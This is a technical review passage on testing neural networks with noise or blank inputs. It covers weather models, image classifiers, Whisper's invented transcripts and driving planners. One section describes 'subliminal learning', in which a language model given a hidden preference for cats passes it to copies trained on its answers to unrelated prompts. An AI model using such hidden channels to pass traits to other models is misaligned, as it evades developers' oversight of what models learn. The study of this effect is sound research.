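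The two pressure fields are also inconsistent. Sea-level pressure is surface pressure corrected for the height of the ground, so over the ocean the two should be practically equal. A forecast in which one is smooth and the other noisy is physically impossible, however realistic the smooth map looks.

Lizerbram and colleagues call a model robust if it handles imperfect or unexpected inputs gracefully and gives a stable prediction. They judge FourCastNetv2 robust by this standard because it still predicted Florence's track well under moderate noise, reduced large errors as the forecast went on, and produced mostly coherent weather from random states. They also caution that the model may be imposing familiar weather patterns instead of following physical laws. It underestimated Florence's strength at every noise level, including zero, which they connect with a general tendency to predict common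 pressure values. The tendency that removes noise could also remove a real but unusual storm.

Lehmann and colleagues compared several models. They added noise as large as each quantity's normal variation to a real state, and in a separate experiment started four of the models from noise alone:

| Model | Two years from a real state | Real state plus noise | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Stable, with seasons | Realistic weather | Realistic weather |
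| SFNO | Stable, with seasons | Realistic weather | Realistic weather |
| Pangu-Weather | No blow-up, but seasons fade | Less noise, but unrealistic fields | Not tested |
| AIFS | Three of nine quantities blow up | Severely disturbed | Unstructured fields |
| GraphCast | Blows up after 9 to 15 months | Severely disturbed | Unstructured fields |
| DLESyM | Stable, with seasons | Noise grows rapidly | Not tested |

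When the added noise was ten times stronger, SFNO's forecasts quickly diverged, but Aurora's did not. Aurora also recovered from noise containing large-scale patterns, which simple averaging over neighbouring points would not remove. It produced realistic weather from a picture of a cat after about 50 steps, or twelve days.

In these runs, Aurora still received the date and a fixed map of land, soil and mountains. When Lehmann and colleagues replaced the map with noise as well, the output stayed noisy, although a small version of Aurora trained without the map did not need it to produce orderly output. The date and map are enough to work out that Siberia is cold in January, but not what the weather is on a particular day. A network could therefore turn noise into something weather-like by replacing it with the average for the place and season.

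### A learned average, a replay or new weather

Shrinking errors cannot rule out such a learned average. Lizerbram and colleagues compared the forecasts from random starts with real weather and found that the errors in sea-level pressure narrowed and centred on zero. Suppose that a is the real weather's departure from the seasonal average and b is the forecast's departure. Then

average squared error = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of a × b

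A random start contains no information about the real departures, so the last term is zero on average. If the forecast is simply the seasonal average, b is zero and the typical error equals the natural variability of the weather. If the forecast is realistic but unrelated to the real weather, b varies as much as a, and the typical error is √2 times as large. A user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) gives the same figure, with guesses of realistic variability having an error 41% above that of the seasonal average. After a random start, the seasonal average therefore has the smallest typical error. Lizerbram and colleagues do not report which of the two levels their errors approached.

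Lehmann and colleagues have better evidence that the network doesn't just produce an average. They started five Aurora rollouts from different noise and measured how much they differed at each point on the map. Near the surface, the rollouts differed about as much as states in the training data do, whereas they would have converged if the network had merely filled in the seasonal average. Higher up, the spread was about three times smaller. The model may produce too little variety there, but part of the gap may also arise because the spread of the training data includes the difference between summer and winter. SFNO gave a spread of similar size.

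The runs that started from a real state plus noise support the same conclusion. The difference between the noisy and clean rollouts first fell as the model removed noise, then rose again within ten days as the two developed different weather. It eventually levelled off for Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* explains that forecast errors normally level off at the difference between two randomly chosen atmospheric states, by which point the forecast contains no information about the particular weather it started from.

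A network can also produce orderly output from noise by replaying its training data. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained a network on 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie* to turn each frame into the next, and the last into the first, much as a weather model turns one state into the next. When they started it from random noise and repeatedly fed its output back in, it reproduced the film's frames in order.

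This works because the stored sequence is an attractor, a pattern that nearby states move towards. The test for an attractor uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes to the input change the output. If all eigenvalues of the Jacobian for one complete pass through the film are smaller than 1 in absolute value, small deviations shrink with each pass and the network returns to the stored frames. In another experiment, a network trained to reproduce 500 photographs started from 20,000 noise images and ended on a training photograph every time. These networks had fitted their small training sets almost perfectly. Weather models train on tens of thousands of states and fit them much less closely, so a complete replay is less likely, but realistic output does not rule it out.

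Different trajectories from different noise are not enough either, because a network can store several sequences. Lehmann and colleagues therefore searched the training data for the closest matches to each forecast state, using real states from 1979 to 2019 within ten calendar days of the same date. They computed

ratio = distance to the nearest real state / distance to the second nearest

and counted a ratio of 0.5 or less as memorisation. For both Aurora and SFNO the ratio stayed close to 1 throughout a one-year rollout.

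Suppose the forecast copies one real state with an error e, and the next closest real state differs from the copied state by c. If the two differences are unrelated, the ratio is e / √(e² + c²), which is below 0.5 only when e is less than 0.58 × c, so a copy with a larger error would pass this test. But a ratio of 0.9 requires e to be about twice c, and a forecast with that much error is hardly a copy. The values near 1 are therefore stronger evidence against replay than the threshold suggests.

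The test has two weaknesses. First, the seasonal average would also score close to 1, because it is about equally far from every real state. The spread between the five runs is needed to rule out that explanation. Second, the distance covers the whole globe, so a single copied storm would barely change it. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) similarly argues that nearest-neighbour tests in general may detect widespread memorisation but are a poorer guide to individual examples.

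The results suggest that Aurora and SFNO do not converge on one average map or replay whole stretches of past weather. Lehmann and colleagues go further, describing this as genuine generalisation. But a network could pass both tests by adding varied, weather-like patterns to the seasonal average, without getting the movement of the air right.

### January weather with a June date

An experiment by Lehmann and colleagues shows how strongly Aurora and AIFS tend towards typical weather. The researchers gave both models the real atmosphere of 1 January 2021 but set the date to 1 June. Within a few days, the forecast temperatures in East Asia had shifted from their January course to the usual June one. When the researchers kept the date fixed throughout a rollout, the seasonal cycle disappeared.

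The real atmosphere would also warm under a June sun, so the direction of the change is reasonable, but the speed is more suspicious. Warming all the air above a square metre of ground by 10°C takes about 100 million joules. Doing that in five days would take a surplus of about 240 watts, roughly what an average square metre of the Earth absorbs from the sun, leaving nothing to offset the heat that escapes to space. This doesn't prove that the forecasts were impossible, because the published temperatures are for two metres above the ground, where air can warm faster than the whole column. Lehmann and colleagues did not run a physics-based model from the same January state under a June sun, which would have given a proper comparison.

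Researchers have made that comparison for carbon dioxide. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes an AI model of the atmosphere joined to a simple ocean and trained on simulated climates that had settled at one, two and four times a recent CO₂ level. When the researchers suddenly quadrupled the CO₂, the simulated atmosphere jumped almost at once to its usual state for that level, gaining heat and moisture much faster than the incoming energy allowed. They concluded that under such conditions the model mainly predicts the typical climate for a given amount of CO₂, not how the atmosphere changes from one step to the next.

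Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, traced the jump to the training data, in which high CO₂ always came with a warm sea. They ran nine new physics-based simulations in which the sea warmed steadily while CO₂ changed at random every 30 days. A model trained partly on these simulations matched the physics-based timing. After a sudden quadrupling of CO₂, its stratosphere took about 60 days to cool, compared with less than 15 in the old model. Forcing the model to conserve energy slowed the jump but did not give the right timing without the new data.

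The date is likely to cause the same problem. A January atmosphere never came with a June date in training, so the models had no examples of how quickly a January atmosphere should change into a June one. Aurora and AIFS may have learned good rules for ordinary weather and still forecast weather that fits the date when the date conflicts with the input atmosphere.

Weather models can drift towards the climate of their training data even when all the inputs are correct, though the effect is weaker. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) tested three models on a simulated climate 2.9°C warmer. All three made useful forecasts, but within ten days AIFS and especially Pangu-Weather had drifted back towards the colder climate they were trained on. GraphCast showed no such drift in the global average. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found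 a similar bias in FourCastNetv2, whose winter land temperatures for 2020 to 2025 resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier.

### Following a small disturbance

A better way to look for learned dynamics is to disturb the atmosphere in one place and watch what happens. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average weather of a season, written x̄, and at every step subtracted the change that the network N would make to that average by itself:

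next state = N(current state) − ( N(x̄) − x̄ )

With this correction, the average stays constant, so any change must come from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it.

In one experiment on a trained weather model, the initial pressure in the middle of the atmosphere was lowered over a small region and the air was left at rest. After an hour, the simulated wind was blowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. It then strengthened and turned clockwise until, by six hours, it was nearly parallel to the pressure contours, as the Earth's rotation requires. The wind turned more slowly on the equator, where the effect of rotation vanishes. In another experiment, tropical lows weaker than about 5 hPa failed to develop, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When all the moisture was removed,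 a strong low also decayed.

A learned average cannot explain these results, because the disturbance would then fade. Replay is also an unlikely explanation, since the starting states were smoother than any real weather. The main weakness is that Hakim and Masanam, who claim only qualitative agreement, compared the results with theory and earlier studies but did not run a physics-based model on the same cases.

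Pangu-Weather settled on unrealistic fields and could not recover after Lehmann and colleagues added noise, even though it had evidently learned a good deal about how air moves. The *Steamboat Willie* network recovered perfectly, although it had learned only a film. Orderly output from noise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for learned dynamics.

Some insensitivity seems to help with forecasting. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances at small scales grow very quickly and spread to larger scales, which is called the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such growth in AI models trained on the usual data, although larger disturbances grew much as they do in physics-based models. They then compared the official versions of Pangu-Weather, which are separate networks with different time steps. The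 24-hour version showed no butterfly effect and made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, small disturbances grew quickly, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

They attribute this to the usual training data, which leave out the fastest and smallest motions. A network can learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without learning how rapidly they magnify errors. This stability helps in predicting next week's weather but is a drawback in estimating the forecast's uncertainty, because the model underestimates how fast the smallest errors grow.

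Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past, which should be harder than predicting the future because friction and mixing in the atmosphere destroy information. Their network still made useful predictions for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards. They reject one possible interpretation, that such models learn weather as they would a video, which runs as easily backwards as forwards. Their reasons include dynamical tests like those of Hakim and Masanam. In a simplified system where they could include every fast variable in the training data, backward prediction broke down, as expected from the physics, and forward prediction became about seven times less accurate.

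### What noise starts reveal about forecast skill

Forecasters measure skill by how well the predicted departures from the seasonal average correlate with the real ones. A correlation of 0.6 is the usual minimum for a useful forecast. From a random starting state, the expected correlation is zero, however realistic the maps look. The 24-hour Pangu-Weather model stays above 0.6 for more than nine days from real starting states, so it clearly uses them. The EEG decoders, by contrast, scored about the same on real data and noise. Without a comparison between real and random inputs, stable output from noise could also mean that a model ignores an input, as some driving planners and robot controllers do.

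Neither weather study was designed to measure this difference. Lizerbram and colleagues measured accuracy in the runs with added noise, for Florence's track and strength and for sea-level pressure worldwide, but only for one model and one starting date. Lehmann and colleagues judged their long rollouts by whether they stayed stable, sharp and seasonal, since nobody can forecast a particular day's weather a year ahead. When they followed small versions of Aurora through training, single-step forecast error correlated only moderately with the accuracy of the seasonal cycle. GraphCast turned noise into more noise, but its forecasts for 2023 were comparable to those of ECMWF's physics-based system.

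## The view that outputs on noise show only how a network extrapolates

GraphCast forecasts real weather well but turns noise into more noise. Both can be true because training only pushes a network towards the correct outputs on real examples and doesn't specify what it should do with noise. The network still computes an output, since its formula accepts any numbers in the right format. On the extrapolation view, that output is a by-product of the network's design, random starting weights and training procedure, and need not reflect what the network learned from real data.

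If this view is right, fluent sentences from noise don't show that a decoder ignores brain signals, and smooth weather maps from noise don't show that a forecasting model is stable. The independence argument still holds, so a null score above chance must come from something other than the noise. The view matters more for low null scores, because the way a network extrapolates can also lower its score.

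### Confident answers to rubbish

In an early demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The last step of such a network, the softmax, turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability is the network's confidence. The researchers counted an error whenever a network gave any class a probability above 50%. One network made this error on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Another, trained on the CIFAR10 photographs, made it on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

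The softmax partly explains the confident answers, because it divides all the probability among the ten digits and has no option for "none of these". But when the experimenters replaced it with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, the network still gave confident answers to 68% of the noise. A simple linear classifier did so for 59.8%, so the problem isn't specific to deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the errors to linearity. In a linear model, doubling the input doubles the scores, apart from a constant, so inputs far from the training data get extreme scores. Their noise was far from the training data, since each of its 784 pixels had a variance of 1, giving the image a typical length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 28. An average MNIST digit has a length of about 9 if its pixels run from 0 to 1. About half of the noise pixels were also negative, while digits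 on that scale have no negative pixels. A radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from stored points, made no errors on the same noise.

The answers were also uneven. Of the digit network's confident errors, 45.3% were fives and none were eights. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, ran white noise through a different digit network, which was 99.2% accurate on real digits, and the network classified most of the noise as eights. The extrapolation view predicts this contrast, because both networks learned to read digits and that task does not determine which digit to assign to noise. However, the noise may have differed as well as the network.

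*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), a better-known study from the same year, presents images that people cannot recognise but that networks classify with over 99% confidence. The researchers searched for these images rather than drawing them at random. One version of the search started from random pixels, altered some of them, and kept a new image whenever it raised the network's confidence in some class. For a network trained on digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced static-like images for every digit at 99.99% confidence. The same search was much less successful on a network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was 21.59%, and only 45 classes had an image at 99% or more.

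A search like this proves that confident mistakes exist, but not that they are common. Goodfellow and colleagues thought a search was unnecessary for small datasets, where drawing inputs at random was enough to find such mistakes, but conceded that one might be necessary for ImageNet.

### Why confidence rises as an input grows

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of the linearity argument for ReLU networks. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For all inputs that switch on the same set of units, the network reduces to a linear formula. The score of class k is then

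score of k = vₖ · x + aₖ

where vₖ holds one weight per pixel and aₖ is a constant. Each pattern of active units has its own weights and constants, and applies in its own region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, and they are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one never comes back into it.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The input moves outwards along a straight line, crosses a finite number of boundaries, and stays in one region from then on. In that region,

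score of k = α × (vₖ · x) + aₖ

If k is the class with the largest vₖ · x, its lead over any other class j grows in proportion to α. The softmax turns these leads into

confidence = 1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of e^(−lead over j))

which approaches 100% as the leads grow. With two classes and a lead of 0.5 × α, for example, the confidence is 62% at α = 1, 92% at α = 5 and 99.9% at α = 14. The proof only requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, and it works for almost every starting input, including noise.

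Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because their pixels were brighter than white. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to pictures with a fixed pixel range. It also does not cover networks with layer normalisation, which is common in language models and cancels much of the effect of a larger input by rescaling the values inside the network.

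For noise within the normal pixel range, Hein and colleagues have measurements instead of a theorem. They made half of the noise by scrambling the pixels of training images and half from uniform random values, then blurred it and restored the contrast. They tested ordinary networks and networks that had also trained on such noise, with the instruction to spread their probability evenly over the classes:

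| Dataset | Ordinary network: test error | Confidence on real images | Confidence on noise | Noise-trained network: test error | Confidence on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 99.1% | 46.3% | 0.74% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 98.0% | 72.0% | 3.50% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.87% | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.87% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 75.1% | 61.4% | 32.74% | 1.0% |

This is some of the best evidence for the extrapolation view. The two CIFAR10 networks have the same error rate on real photographs, but one is 82.5% confident on noise and the other is 10% confident, the lowest possible with ten classes. An observer who saw only their outputs on noise could not tell that they are equally good at the task. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same on a smaller scale. Training a digit network on Gaussian noise removed all its errors on such noise without harming its accuracy on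 digits.

The extra training fixed less than one might conclude from the table. Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the input that made the network most confident, and the noise-trained CIFAR10 network's confidence on those inputs averaged 98.5%. It had learned to be unsure about one way of generating noise, but its behaviour on nearby images was still largely accidental.

### Why predictions drift towards a constant

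Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a tendency that seems to contradict the theorem. As inputs become less like the training data, they found, a network's predictions often move towards a single constant output, the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network could not see its input at all:

best constant = the c that minimises the average of loss(c, yᵢ) over the training answers yᵢ

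The best constant output depends on the loss. For squared error it is the average target, and for the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, it is the list of class frequencies.

Kang and colleagues start their explanation with a single layer, which multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training tends to produce weight matrices that respond strongly to only a few directions, those in which real inputs vary. Values from an unfamiliar input lie more outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them. The next layers repeat this until little of the input is left and the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal vanished completely near the end of the network, and the result was close to the best constant output.

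They tested the tendency on eight image and text datasets, with three different losses. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the best constant. They also proved that the shrinking can occur on unfamiliar inputs in a simplified ReLU network, assuming that no input has a length above 1. This result doesn't conflict with Hein and colleagues' theorem, which is about inputs that grow without limit.

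The X-ray network from the worked example shows what this does to a null-input test. With 70% healthy patients, a constant probability p for "healthy" has an average loss of

−0.7 × ln p − 0.3 × ln (1 − p)

This is lowest where 0.7 / p = 0.3 / (1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. Suppose one network is right about 90% of real X-rays and another has learned only the class frequencies. If both revert fully to the best constant on noise, both output 70% "healthy" and 30% "ill" for every noise image, so both always choose "healthy" and have a null score of 70%. They differ only on real X-rays, where the first network varies its answers and the second still outputs 70/30. Two networks can therefore give identical answers to noise even though one has learned to classify X-rays and the other has not.

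The choice of loss can also change what equally capable networks do with unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten classes in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. Always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Networks trained to predict the points for each option abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, whose training never included abstaining as a correct answer, almost never abstained, even though they earned about as many points on familiar images.

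Outputs tend to drift toward the best constant, but they don't always do so. The ordinary CIFAR10 network in the table had 82.5% confidence on noise, whereas the best constant for ten equally common classes gives each one 10%. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages, moving away from the best constant, as the experimenters added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels. They suspect that it had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, in which case its response to noise came directly from something it had learned about faces.

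### Speech recognisers and audio without speech

Whisper transcribes clear speech well, so it must use the sound it receives. Yet Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the speech-free files they tested. Orderly output from an uninformative input is therefore not enough to show that a model never learned to use that kind of input.

Much of the text Whisper invents has little to do with the sound. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 speech-free clips to fixed lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. When a clip of a new length produced text, that text matched the original clip's less than a third of the time. At one and thirty seconds, about 84% of the invented text came from a list of thirty stock phrases. This resembles the drift towards a constant, with a few common phrases in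 place of the class frequencies, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism is responsible. The sound does have some influence, since Whisper sometimes transcribed animal noises as "meow" or "woof", which are reasonable descriptions of the audio but not correct transcripts.

Newer measurements give higher rates. Zolkepli tested Whisper on 4,421 real clips in which a speech detector had found no speech. Every version released by OpenAI wrote words for all of them, while a version further trained on Malaysian speech did so for only 8.5%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.6% for the small version of Whisper and 86.9% for large-v3. These two rates are not directly comparable with the others because they measure how many clips Whisper's internal filter let through as speech.

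Other recognisers have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested four other systems on noise files. These produced text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system, which learned to detect when a signal was uncertain.

Invented text also appears in ordinary use, when people pause. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found it in roughly 1% of transcriptions. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that 38% of those contained explicit harms, such as violent content or false claims of authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues saw higher rates in recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity. Barański and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding speech-free sound to 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed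 correctly. The original recordings averaged ten seconds. They detected repeated or stock phrases in 0.3% of the transcripts when the added sound lasted one second and in 44.5% when it lasted thirty seconds.

Whisper's response to non-speech can be changed with little effect on how it handles speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports cutting invented text by over 80% with no loss of recognition accuracy. Aparin and colleagues found a few internal features that distinguished the clips that got past the filter from those it stopped, and adjusted those features as the model ran, without retraining it. This lowered the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small increase in errors on speech. If Whisper invented text because it was failing to use the audio, changes that left speech recognition almost unaffected should not have removed so much of that text.

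However, Whisper is not a pure case of extrapolation. Its 680,000 hours of training audio came from the internet with transcripts that nobody checked by hand. Aparin and colleagues point out that silence, music or background noise in this audio may have come with arbitrary text. If so, training gave Whisper bad examples of what to write when nobody speaks. Only about 3% of Barański and colleagues' files were artificial noise or silence, and the rest were recordings of the kinds of sound found in internet videos. So the results show that a model can respond badly to non-speech and well to speech, but not that its responses to non-speech are unrelated to its training.

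### Digit templates from noise

Borji and Lin's experiment contradicts the strong form of the extrapolation view, which holds that outputs on noise contain no trace of what a network learned. They gave their digit network a million white-noise images, sorted them by the digit the network assigned, and averaged the images in each group. For the digits 0 to 7, a person can easily recognise the digit in the average.

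The method comes from research on vision, and a linear model shows why it works. Suppose a network classifies a noise image n as a three whenever w · n is large, where w holds one weight per pixel. By chance, the images classified as threes are slightly brighter where w is positive and slightly darker where it is negative. Everything else about them is random, so averaging them cancels it and leaves a picture of w. Each image contains very little of this pattern, so the method needs many. Borji and Lin could begin to make out the digits after about 10,000 images.

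They then used the averages as templates for a crude classifier, assigning each real digit to the template it matched best. This classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The templates' only information about real digits came through the network's answers to noise, so at least some of the weights that produce those answers must also be useful for reading digits. That information is modest, though, since averages of the real training digits, used in the same way, scored 63.1%.

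A template's appearance is a poor guide to how much information it contains. Templates from a simpler model, logistic regression, did not resemble digits at all but classified 47.6% of real digits correctly. For CIFAR10, the templates were unrecognisable but scored 23.7%, not far below the 28.7% for averages of real training photographs.

On ImageNet the method nearly failed. Even with noise that imitated some of the structure of photographs, the best accuracy was 0.18%, against 0.1% for guessing. Two of the seven networks, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, each put all one million noise images into just one of the 1,000 classes, which left no classes to compare. Borji and Lin used noise images much smaller than the photographs these networks had trained on, and larger ones might have worked better.

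Nguyen and colleagues found similar traces in their searches. When they used an image generator that tends to produce regular patterns, the images that scored highest for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and those for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the rich structure of such images to the generator. The generator can explain the regular patterns, but not why the stitching appeared for "baseball".

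### A student that learns digits from noise

An experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025 shows a stronger trace. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Each network has thirteen outputs, one for each digit and three extra ones that correspond to no digit. A "teacher" network trains on MNIST in the usual way, with the extra outputs ignored. A "student" network starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains, without any digits or labels, to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of uniform noise. Afterwards, the student classifies real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, ranging from 26% to 76% between runs.

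The teacher's three extra outputs depend on the same inner layers as its ten digit outputs. As the teacher learned digits, these layers changed, and the extra outputs changed with them. The student has to reproduce those changes. Because it started from the same weights, it tends to do so by changing its own inner layers in a similar way.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give the mathematics for the simplest case, in which teacher and student each take one small step. Let r be the error in the digit outputs for a real digit. Let G be the matrix of how each weight affects those outputs, and H the matrix of how each weight affects the extra outputs for a noise image. Leaving out the step sizes:

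teacher's change in weights = −G r

student's change in weights = H Hᵀ × (teacher's change) = −H Hᵀ G r

change in the student's digit outputs = Gᵀ × (student's change) = −M Mᵀ r, with M = Gᵀ H

The teacher's correction pointed along −r. The inner product of the student's change with that direction is rᵀ M Mᵀ r, which is the squared length of Mᵀ r and so is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the right answer or not at all. If it had started from other weights, its G and H would differ from the teacher's, so the inner product would no longer be a squared length and could be positive or negative.

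Over many steps the guarantee no longer holds exactly, but Kitkana and Arora found that most of the effect remains. The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit reading 78% of the time. The average cosine between the steps and that direction was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. When they removed this component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but read digits with 10.1% accuracy, which is chance level.

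Li and colleagues' own experiments show how much depends on the set-up:

| Student | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same starting weights, inner layers frozen | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, only inner layers trained | 73.1% |
| No training | 8.4% |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that the student's accuracy stayed near 10% when only its biases could change. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply with the number of extra outputs, up to somewhere between five and ten, and that the student learned more from noise than from real MNIST images. They think this is because noise activates the inner layers in more directions than digits do. If so, noise is useful for probing a network's weights but a poor test of how it handles digits.

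These conditions limit what the result means for null-input tests. A tester normally doesn't have the network's original random weights and has no reason to train a copy of it. Without the same initial weights, the student learned nothing from the teacher's outputs on noise. The outputs contain the information, but inspecting or scoring them does not reveal it.

Many language models share starting weights because developers often train several variants from one base model. Li and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, a hidden preference for cats and had it answer prompts unrelated to animals. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on the answers. Copies trained on answers to random numbers named the cat as their favourite animal 90.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for the original. The rate was 63.1% for copies trained on answers to random gibberish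 and 34.3% for copies trained on answers to medical questions.

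## Does an unchanged output mean robustness or an ignored input?

Suppose an engineer adds noise to a car's camera images and the planned path stays the same. The planner may have filtered out the noise, which would be a strength, or it may have been ignoring the camera, in which case no change to the images could have altered the path. The unchanged path is consistent with both explanations, and the same ambiguity affects any claim of robustness based on steady output under noise, including the claim about weather models that produce plausible weather from random starting states.

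### Two planners with identical noise results

Two hypothetical planners both receive camera images and the car's current speed. Planner A looks for obstacles and holds the current speed if it can't detect anything in the image. Planner B holds the current speed whatever the image shows. The test item is a recording of a clear road on which the human driver held a steady speed, so holding the current speed counts as correct.

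| Camera image | Correct plan | Planner A (uses the camera) | Planner B (ignores it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Hold speed | Holds speed | Holds speed |
| Clear road with mild noise | Hold speed | Holds speed | Holds speed |
| Pure noise | Hold speed (the answer for the clear road) | Holds speed | Holds speed |
| Same road with a lorry parked in the lane | Brake | Brakes | Holds speed |

The lorry makes the last image a counterfactual input, and only that row separates the planners.

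A definition of robustness that avoids the problem needs two conditions. With x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and z for the side input:

if the correct answer stays the same, f(x′, z) should equal f(x, z)

if the correct answer changes, f(x′, z) should change to the new answer

Noise tests check only the first condition. Planner B meets it perfectly, and probably better than planner A, whose filter will sometimes fail. A planner that never uses its camera could therefore rank first for stability under noise.

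Ordinary scores would separate the two planners if the test set contained enough parked lorries. The ambiguity is serious when the side input gives an acceptable answer for nearly every test item, as it did in the best-known driving tests.

### Driving with blank images

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined a planner called VAD. VAD uses images from several cameras to detect other road users, map the lanes and propose a path for the next three seconds. It also receives the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, known as the ego status. The test used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured how far the proposed path was from the one the human driver took. Such a test is called open-loop because the car never follows the proposed path and the next image doesn't depend on it.

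The experimenters corrupted the images or the speed and left everything else intact:

| Change | Detection score | Map score | Average path error | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Snow added to images | 36.1 | 29.4 | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
| Rain added to images | 29.1 | 13.0 | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% |
| Blank images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
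| Speed halved | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

VAD's planner coped with rain because it barely needed the images for this test. In rain, VAD lost most of its map, yet its path error rose by only 8 centimetres and its collision rate fell slightly. Those results alone would look like robustness, but blank images, which left VAD with no map and no detected road users, raised the error by just one centimetre more than rain did. The images still had some effect on the planner, since blank ones raised collisions by about 60% and kerb collisions by 50%, though from low levels.

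The speed had far more influence. When the experimenters set it to 100 metres per second and kept the ordinary street images, the planned position after three seconds was 306 metres from the real one, roughly the distance a car would travel in that time at that speed.

Li and colleagues also ran a control similar to a noise/noise run. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on the ego status and the driving command ("left", "right" or "straight"), without camera input. Its average error was 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's 0.37, though it hit kerbs a little more often. Ego-MLP does well partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually close enough.

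The images do contain useful information about the path. A simple planner that Li and colleagues built to work from images alone had an error of 0.55 metres, compared with 0.83 for a rule that continues straight at the current speed. When they added the ego status to this planner, the error fell to 0.35 metres, the same as Ego-MLP's. Its internal map of the surroundings was then mostly active close to the car and often behind it, whereas the activity without ego status was concentrated on the road ahead. They think the speed removed the need to learn from the images.

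### Newer driving tests

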